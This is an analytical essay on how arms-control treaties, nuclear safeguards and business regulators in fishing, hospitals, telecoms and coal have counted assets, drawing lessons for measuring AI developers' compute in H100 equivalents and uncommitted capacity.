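Treaties that limit counts give governments a reason to improve whatever is left uncounted. SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, counted missile launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not show what was inside the missiles. *SALT I* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the launcher numbers.

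| Item | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

Either country could go above its starting level of submarine tubes only by dismantling older launchers.

The Soviet Union had about 2,350 launchers to America's 1,710, but *SALT Treaties* points out that the SALT agreement left out bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, and that the United States also had more warheads. It had begun to fit its missiles with multiple independently targeted re-entry vehicles (MIRVs; Russian Life, 2007), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets.

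American officials knew that SALT I's limit on launchers did not restrict their programme to put multiple warheads (MIRVs) on each missile. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman missile force from about 1,100 to about 2,100, and the government had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so the launcher count would not have shown the increase. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs a few years later, and its large missiles could carry many warheads each. SALT I guarded against part of this danger by prohibiting both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones.

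Negotiators then chose counts that more closely measured the threat they feared. The contents page of the *SALT TWO Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists a separate limit on MIRVs and a protocol on verifying it. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads as well as 1,600 missiles and bombers. It assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, so inspectors could calculate the total from the number of missiles deployed, without opening every one.

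That rule removed the advantage that the launcher limit had given to missiles with more warheads. It works like the weight given to each chip type when compute is counted in H100 equivalents (H100e). Missiles were easier to weight than chips because the relative value of chips changes with the task.

### Five classes of equipment

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, limited weapons by number and counted every tank as one, whatever its age. It allowed each group 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

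Even simple counts required precise definitions. A battle tank, for example, had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. Countries exchanged lists of their equipment every year, by unit and location, and inspectors visited sites to check them. Such thresholds stay useful for longer with tanks than with chips. A 16-tonne tank built to avoid the limit would be a worse tank, whereas Nvidia's A800 chip fell outside the American rule of 2022 without losing any arithmetic speed.

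The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did not cover everything that contributes to military strength. Lussier, who analysed NATO's draft for the US Congressional Budget Office, looked only at the Army and the tactical air forces because the treaty would not directly limit the rest of the American military. The treaty also applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and before signing it the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals. Similarly, a national chip inventory could miss accelerators that a developer uses abroad.

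Counting every tank as one also affected which tanks countries kept. The United States and Germany gave some of their newer tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which scrapped older models to stay within their limits. NATO ended up with fewer but, on average, better tanks. The treaty still led to the destruction of many thousands of weapons, and for years it gave each side detailed, verified information about the other's forces. That exchange depended on governments' willingness to continue it. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

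### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors count material instead of weapons. Unlike AI regulators, they have an amount that physics links to a specific danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not secretly diverting material to bombs. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates the "conversion time", how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

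| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Metal uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

No comparable figure exists for compute. Any that regulators chose would fall as methods improved, whereas new research does not lower the 8-kilogram figure.

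Conversion times are easier to adapt to chips. The IAEA uses them to decide how soon inspectors need to detect a diversion. A regulator could likewise ask how quickly a developer could switch each batch of chips to training. Switching chips that the developer controls might take days, while a cloud partner's chips might not be available at all. Quarterly reports would often come too late, because a large cluster can reach 10^26 operations within weeks.

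To check whether anything is missing, inspectors use the material balance equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg should have 520 kg at the end. If it finds 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for.

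At plants that handle powders and liquids, small discrepancies are normal because nobody can measure every container perfectly. For a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. If such a plant handles 800 kg a year, one standard deviation is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors investigate only discrepancies so large that measurement error alone would exceed them once in 20 balances, they would notice a real loss of 8 kg only about a quarter of the time.

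Chips avoid this difficulty because they are separate objects with serial numbers. The IAEA expects MUF to be zero where an operator counts whole items, such as fuel assemblies, and treats any other result as a problem to investigate. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 accelerators, receives 40,000 and returns 5,000. If inspectors find 134,200 at the end, the missing 800 cannot be measurement error.

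Some of the tricks on the agency's list would also work with chips. A state may falsify its shipping records, replace missing items with dummies, or borrow material from another site while inspectors are visiting. Inspectors can make borrowing harder by checking serial numbers against a list covering all the operator's sites and by visiting several sites at once.

A balance can also add up perfectly and still leave out a secret site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. Such discoveries led the IAEA to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Under an additional protocol introduced in 1997, states also provide information about uranium mines and other early stages of production. Chip manufacturers' sales records could serve the same purpose for compute inventories.

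### Centrifuges in Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers combined a count of centrifuges with a limit on the enriched uranium they had already produced. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises its share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors typically need uranium with a few per cent of this isotope, and bombs need about 90 per cent.

*Annex I* of the Iran nuclear agreement, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), allowed Iran to operate 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at its Natanz plant for ten years. Another 1,044 could stay at a second plant, Fordow, where Iran agreed not to enrich uranium for 15 years. The total of 6,104 was about a third of what Iran had installed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015).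 Iran had to put the surplus in monitored storage and could take out a machine only to replace a broken one of the same type, after inspectors had confirmed the failure.

Iran also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to cut its stock from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that the 5,060 machines could produce 1,400 to 2,000 kg of low-enriched uranium gas a year. At that rate, Iran would reach the 300 kg limit in two to three months and then have to export the material, dilute it or stop producing it.

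A simple count of centrifuges would have been easy to defeat, because Iran's IR-2m and IR-4 models are probably three to five times as productive as the IR-1. Engineers compare centrifuges using the separative work unit (SWU), which measures the effort of splitting uranium into a richer and a poorer part:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, waste and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. The Bipartisan Policy Center's estimate implies that the 5,060 IR-1s could do roughly 3,400 to 4,900 SWU a year if the waste contained 0.4 per cent uranium-235.

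The same equation shows why the agreement also needed a stock limit. The table estimates how long those machines would take to make one significant quantity of 90 per cent enriched uranium, ignoring the time needed to rearrange the plant. It assumes that when the feed is already enriched, the waste has the same uranium-235 concentration as natural uranium.

| Enriched stock at the start | Work still needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
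|---|---|---|
| None | 4,700 SWU | 12–17 months |
| 300 kg at 3.67% | 3,900 SWU | 10–14 months |
| 10,000 kg at 3.67% | 1,500 SWU | 4–5 months |

The agreement was meant to keep this time, known as breakout time, at a year or more. With the old stock, the same number of centrifuges would have needed less than half as long. If Iran had also used centrifuges four times as productive, it would have needed about a month.

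SWUs are a better measure for comparing centrifuges than H100e is for comparing chips, because every centrifuge does the same job. The Iran nuclear deal still did not rely on conversion to SWUs alone. It allowed Iran to produce enriched uranium with only one type of centrifuge and limited research on newer types. Iran could test its IR-6 and IR-8 models only in small numbers, had to remix the enriched and depleted uranium from those tests, and needed approval from a joint commission to build a prototype of any new design.

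The nuclear agreement's limits slowed the spread of better centrifuges but did not remove Iran's knowledge of how to make them. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran installed advanced centrifuges in large numbers and enriched uranium to 60 per cent. A chip limit would be weaker because better software keeps making existing accelerators more useful, while an IR-1 centrifuge stays roughly as productive as when Iran built it.

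A trained model stores computation much as enriched uranium stores the work of centrifuges. A developer can reuse that computation by training the model further or distilling it, but a compute inventory does not list the models a developer already has. A limit on stocks would also be hard to apply to models, because a developer can keep a copy of any model it hands over, whereas Iran could reduce its stock of uranium by sending it abroad.

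## Counts in fishing, health care, telecoms and competition law

Regulators have also counted the assets of businesses. Businesses resemble AI developers more than armies do. European law limits the size of fishing fleets, many American states have restricted new hospital beds, and the American telecoms regulator adds up each operator's radio frequencies. In 1974 the US Supreme Court judged a coal company by the coal it had left to sell.

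### Tonnage and engine power

The EU limits its fishing fleets because too many boats can exhaust a fish stock. *Regulation (EU) No 1380/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) defines a vessel's fishing capacity as its gross tonnage, a measure of its enclosed volume, and its engine power in kilowatts. It capped both for each member state's fleet from the start of 2014. Spain's caps were 423,550 gross tons and 964,826 kilowatts.

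Countries run an entry and exit scheme to keep within the ceilings. An owner can add a boat without public money only after boats with at least the same capacity have left the fleet. If the government pays an owner to withdraw a boat, nobody may replace that capacity. Each country also keeps a register of its vessels, with their owners, gear and activity, and the European Commission publishes a combined version. A public compute inventory might look much like this combined register.

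With two separate ceilings, officials do not have to decide how many kilowatts one ton is worth, a choice that would greatly affect how large vessels compare with small ones. According to a summary published by the European Parliament, the EU had 78,379 fishing vessels at the start of 2018. Boats under 12 metres made up 85 per cent of the fleet but had only 38 per cent of its engine power and 11 per cent of its tonnage. The average larger vessel therefore had about nine times the engine power of the average small boat and about 45 times the tonnage.

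Neither measure shows how good a boat is at finding and catching fish. *Technological Development in Fisheries Management*, a research review, estimates that new technology raises catchability by 3.2 per cent a year on average. Catchability is the share of a fish stock that a given amount of fishing removes. The gains, which researchers call technological creep, come from better electronics, nets, engines, deck machinery and ways of handling the catch. According to the University of British Columbia, a 2019 study by Palomares and Pauly drew on more than 50 earlier studies and found that a fleet's catching power grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years.

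At these rates, a fleet that stayed at its ceiling from the start of 2014 to the start of 2026 could catch between 27 and 46 per cent more by the end, with the same number of days at sea and fish in the water. The kilowatt ceiling would prevent some of this gain, because part of it comes from more powerful engines, but the entry and exit scheme would do little about the rest. An owner who scrapped a trawler with 20-year-old equipment and built a new one of the same tonnage and power could get nearly twice the catching power.

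Over longer periods, creep can add more to fishing power than new boats and engines do, so a count of boats and engines can miss most of the growth. Rousseau, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources*, found that fishing capacity and effort had more than doubled since 1950 in all but the most industrialised regions. If catching power also doubled every 35 years, each unit of capacity became about four times as effective over the same period.

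The EU has revised its count several times without adjusting it for creep. Under earlier rules, it changed countries' reference levels after remeasuring the fleet. It also required owners who used public aid to replace an engine to install one with at least 20 per cent less power, except in small-scale coastal fishing. If catching power fell in proportion, that would offset about seven years of creep at 3.2 per cent a year.

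It is hard to tell how much the ceilings achieved. By 2018 the fleet had only about three-quarters of the tonnage and power that the ceilings allowed in total, so something else must have been limiting it in many countries, possibly falling catches, quotas or paid scrapping.

The same problem develops much faster in AI. Mertens and colleagues measured shared progress of a factor of 7.5 in about two years, which would take fishing boats 64 years at 3.2 per cent a year. A fisheries regulator can leave a ceiling unchanged for a decade and it will still roughly indicate what the fleet can catch, but a fixed ceiling in H100e would be out of date within months.

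### Beds and equipment

New York introduced the first American certificate-of-need law in 1964. Under such a law, a hospital must convince a state agency that the area needs a new facility before it can build one. Supporters believed that hospitals were competing by building too much and that patients and insurers paid for it. A federal act of 1974 pressed the remaining states to follow. A report for the Maine Legislature (1982) explains that Maine passed its law in 1978 to comply with that act, which required state agencies to review hospitals' spending on equipment as well as on buildings.

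Salkever and Bice (1976), in *The Impact of Certificate of Need Controls on Hospital Investment*, examined whether the early certificate-of-need laws reduced hospital investment or only redirected it. They estimated that total investment was no lower under the laws, and that hospitals added fewer beds but spent more on new services and equipment.

Salkever and Bice suggested two reasons: the agencies concentrated on beds, and hospitals that still had money and wanted to grow spent it on other things. Salkever and Bice were still wary of extending the controls to everything, because agencies would then have had to judge a great many small purchases.

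The *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies*, compiled by the Institute for Justice, a campaign group, includes a 1976 study by Fred Hellinger which found that hospitals increased their investment before certificate-of-need laws took effect. Hellinger considered this a failure of the policy, but the Institute for Justice classes it as a benefit because patients gained access to more facilities in the short run. A law that capped developers' hardware could cause a similar rush to buy chips before it took effect, though a law that only required reports would give developers much less reason to hurry.

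Later research is divided on whether hospitals moved their money elsewhere. Hellinger (2009) notes that several studies found little effect on the number of beds or the cost of care. Another study, by Cromwell, found that the laws reduced beds but had no effect on other hospital investment. If Cromwell was right, total investment probably fell slightly. Conover and Sloan found in 1998 that the laws held down costs modestly, but that spending did not surge in several states that repealed them.

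Part of the disagreement may come from the method. The early studies mostly recorded whether a state had a programme, or for how long, so they averaged strict agencies with lax ones. States also chose when to adopt the laws, and those where hospitals were already expanding quickly may have adopted them first, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

The federal government never imposed the penalties in the 1974 act and later withdrew its requirement. Hellinger counted 13 states that had dropped their programmes by the mid-1990s.

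Salkever and Bice's result is still a useful warning against counting only one kind of asset. If they were right, a regulator who counted only beds would have thought hospitals were growing more slowly, while one who tracked total spending would have seen no slowdown. The perpetual inventory method, which starts from money invested, would also have included the new equipment. But neither spending nor an estimate based on it would have shown whether the hospitals could treat more patients.

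### Megahertz

Mobile operators need radio spectrum to carry calls and data. The Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Policy* (2014) explains that governments divide spectrum into bands by frequency and generally license each band for a particular area. The amount an operator holds is the total width of its bands. For instance, a licence for frequencies between 700 and 710 megahertz (MHz) counts as 10 MHz.

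When an operator wants to buy licences or take over a rival, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applies a spectrum screen, adding up the spectrum the operator would hold in each local market after the deal. *FCC Spells Out Spectrum Screen Policies* (Zeman, 2014) reports that the FCC examines the deal case by case if the total would be more than a third of the available spectrum. Exceeding a third does not by itself block the deal. The screen lets officials pass over most local markets quickly and spend their time on the few where one company might hold too much.

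How much spectrum makes up a third of the total depends on which frequencies are counted. The FCC's *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings* (2012) opened a review of the whole approach. When the review ended two years later, the FCC added several bands to the list and removed 22.5 MHz that it no longer considered available to mobile operators. The frequencies that belong on the list change as technology does. According to the Congressional Research Service, mobile equipment generally worked best below 3 gigahertz (GHz), or 3,000 MHz, but by 2014 the industry also wanted frequencies up to 5 GHz.

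The bigger dispute was whether every megahertz should count the same. Sprint, then one of the four national operators, held much of its spectrum around 2.5 GHz, while AT&T and Verizon held most of the spectrum below 1 GHz. Sprint wanted the FCC to weight each band by its value. Meyer (2014), in *Spectrum screen reset to Sprint's dismay*, reports that the FCC instead widened the range of bands in the screen and put more emphasis on deals involving spectrum below 1 GHz.

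Low frequencies travel farther and pass through walls more easily, and the FCC (2014) referred to their "superior propagation" in its auction rules. In the simplest model, with comparable antennas and nothing in the way, a signal at 600 MHz reaches four times as far as one at 2,400 MHz, so each tower covers 16 times the area. This is a great advantage in the countryside. In a crowded city, operators need many towers close together anyway, and a megahertz of spectrum carries as much data at 2,400 MHz as at 600 MHz. No single weight for low-frequency spectrum would be right for both places, just as no single weight for an H20 is right for both training and inference.

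The FCC kept the unweighted total and added a second test. CommLawBlog's *Spectrum Hold 'Em* (2014) attributes the decision to the differences between low and high bands and their effects on competition. If a deal would give an operator more than a third of the spectrum below 1 GHz, the FCC treats this as an "enhanced factor", which makes approval harder to get.

If a market has 600 MHz of suitable spectrum, including 135 MHz below 1 GHz, the ordinary test applies above 200 MHz and the low-band test applies above 45 MHz.

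| Operator | Below 1 GHz | Above 1 GHz | Total | Test exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 MHz | 90 MHz | 150 MHz | Low-band |
| B | 15 MHz | 195 MHz | 210 MHz | Ordinary |

Each operator exceeds the limit in one test. With a single weighted total, the result would depend on the weight. Neither operator would have a third of the market if each low-band megahertz counted as three, but A would, and B would not, if it counted as five.

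Auction prices, a seemingly neutral way to weight spectrum, changed so sharply that weights based on 2015 prices would have been badly out of date by 2017. In early 2015 bidders paid more than $40 billion for 65 MHz of mostly paired spectrum between about 1.7 and 2.2 GHz. Two years later, they paid about $20 billion for 70 MHz around 600 MHz. The low band cost less than half as much per megahertz, despite its longer range. Operators' finances and needs had changed between the two auctions, so the prices do not prove that the FCC was wrong about low frequencies.

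Competitors soon tried to use the new test. In a letter described by RCR Wireless, industry groups and operators asked the FCC to look closely at AT&T purchases that would take the company above 45 MHz of low-band spectrum in several markets. The FCC also went beyond screening when it auctioned the 600 MHz band. It set aside up to 30 MHz in each area to keep a few companies from acquiring too much low-band spectrum, and it restricted resale for six years.

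An operator that cannot get more spectrum can serve more customers by building more towers, since distant towers can reuse the same frequencies. The spectrum screen does not account for this, so it is a better guide to what an operator holds than to how many customers it can serve. The screen's effect on competition is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the deals that operators never proposed for fear of failing it.

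A hardware regulator could copy the second test by counting the chips a developer has in large, tightly connected sites, alongside its total H100e. A developer might then qualify on either figure, so officials would not have to agree on how much more weight to give a connected chip.

### Coal already sold

American competition law forbids a company from buying another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. In 1959 Material Service, which owned the deep-mining company Freeman, gained control of United Electric, a surface coal-mining company. General Dynamics then bought Material Service. The government sued in 1967, relying mainly on production figures. Freeman and United Electric together had produced 21.8 per cent of Illinois's coal that year, and the industry was becoming more concentrated.

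In *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against using past production to measure coal companies' competitive strength. By then, power companies bought most American coal, usually under long contracts at prices set in advance. A mine's output therefore mostly reflected contracts it had won years earlier. To compete for new contracts, a company needed coal it had not yet promised to anyone. The majority called reserves "the best measure of a company's ability to compete" in such a market.

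Measured by its reserves, United Electric was much weaker than its production suggested. It ranked fifth in Illinois by production but tenth by reserves. It had about 52 million tons of minable coal, and all but 4 million were already under contract. At its 1967 rate of production, it had about nine years of coal left but only about eight months' worth to offer new customers. Some power companies had signed contracts with United Electric only because Freeman's reserves guaranteed the supply.

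The majority thought stocks were a better measure than sales only in some industries. For groceries and beer, it reasoned, last year's sales are a good guide to next year's, because distribution networks and brands last. Reserves mattered more in coal because long contracts had made current output a poor guide to a company's ability to win new business.

Justice Douglas, who wrote the dissent, agreed that uncommitted reserves would be a better indicator than total output, but he complained that the lower court had never worked out either company's share of them. He also objected that the court had looked at United Electric's reserves at the time of the trial in 1970, although the companies had come under common control in 1959. United Electric had committed 21 million tons in 1968 alone, after the government sued. Without those contracts, its uncommitted reserves might have been as high as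 25 million tons.

The dissent also pointed out that United Electric had millions of tons of deeper coal and had run a deep mine as recently as 1954. The majority replied that the company had no current ability to mine this coal and could not find more coal near the surface. The two sides disagreed partly about how quickly a company can make an unusable asset usable, a question that also arises when an AI developer has chips it is unfamiliar with.

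Other evidence confirms that measuring the coal industry by output gave different results from measuring it by reserves. In *United States v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that Freeman, the second-largest producer in Illinois, ranked only eighth by reserves among 37 midwestern companies. *The State of Competition in the Coal Industry*, a U.S. General Accounting Office (GAO) study, found that the four largest companies produced 25 per cent of the country's coal in 1976 and that ownership of reserves was even more dispersed.

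GAO's *Inaccurate Estimates Of Western Coal Reserves Should Be Corrected* urged the government to publish its methods for estimating reserves and to collect figures from the companies that leased the land. During the 1990s, American mines reduced the reserves they controlled while their capacity grew, so a small reserve no longer necessarily meant that a company was in decline.

### Compute already promised to customers

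The court's reasoning applies to AI developers because they also commit their capacity in advance. If Larkfield's contract to supply its assistant commits 140,000 of its 150,000 accelerators, only 10,000 are free to train a new model.

Coal can be burned only once, but a chip becomes available again when a contract ends. A regulator would therefore need to know how much compute is free by a given date:

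U(t) = S(t) − C(t)

Here U(t) is the developer's uncommitted compute at date t, S(t) is the compute it will hold on that date, and C(t) is the part it will still owe to customers. The table compares two invented developers that neither gain nor lose chips.

| | Developer A (H100e) | Developer B (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 400,000 | 250,000 |
| Promised to customers today | 250,000 | 20,000 |
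| Free today | 150,000 | 230,000 |
| Still promised in 90 days | 150,000 | 20,000 |
| Free in 90 days | 250,000 | 230,000 |

B could start a larger training run than A today, but in three months A could start the larger one. A regulator who wanted early warning of new models would need both figures.

SpaceX's leases show how such a calculation might work. SpaceXAI had 1.1 million H100e left in mid-2026. If the roughly 280,000 promised to Google come out of that total, and it has added none since, it would have about 820,000. Ending Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, once the notice terms allow, would bring the figure back to about 1.1 million.

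For a developer that rents compute, the closest equivalent to coal reserves is the compute that suppliers have promised it. Anthropic's $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun in June 2026 are therefore a better indicator of its future training capacity than its current chips. A lease would reduce the supplier's uncommitted compute and increase the developer's.

Promises to users are looser than coal contracts. A power station needs a certain amount of coal, whereas most subscribers to an AI assistant have no right to a particular number of chips. A developer can limit their usage, give them a smaller model or make its software more efficient, and use the chips it saves for training. A regulator should therefore subtract only compute that a contract specifically guarantees. Otherwise a developer could exclude most of its hardware from the count by classifying it as customer service.

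Douglas's point about dates suggests another way to distort the figure. A developer that expected a regulator to measure its uncommitted compute could sign a long contract with a friendly company shortly beforehand and cancel it later. Notice periods and a rule that ignored contracts between affiliates would help to expose this. Even an accurate figure measures only a developer's ability to build a better model, not the scale at which it can run its existing ones.

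### The four cases compared

The four measures differ in how alike the counted items were and in what companies could use instead.

| Field | What regulators counted | How uniform it was | What companies could use instead | How the measure changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Tonnage and engine power | Similar boats differ greatly in catching power | Sonar, better nets and other equipment | The EU remeasured the fleet but did not adjust for creep |
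| Hospitals | Mainly beds | Easy to count, though the care differs | New services and equipment | At least 13 states repealed their laws |
| Telecoms | Megahertz | Equal in width but not in range | More towers | The FCC changed the list of bands and added a low-band test |
| Coal | Uncommitted tons | Fairly uniform, if the company can mine it | Another company's reserves | The court preferred uncommitted reserves to past output |

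Tons of coal were the most suitable units to add up, because one ton can usually fulfil a contract as well as another of similar quality. An H100e is more like a megahertz of spectrum, a uniform unit whose usefulness varies.

Companies had the strongest reason to look for substitutes where the count limited what they could own. Boat owners and hospitals could still grow by improving whatever the limit left out, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each launcher and Nvidia redesigned chips to fit within the export rules. The spectrum screen only decides which deals the FCC examines closely, so an operator gains less by avoiding it than a boat owner gains by getting around a limit. An AI developer would likewise gain less by avoiding a hardware count that triggered inspection than by avoiding one that capped its chips.
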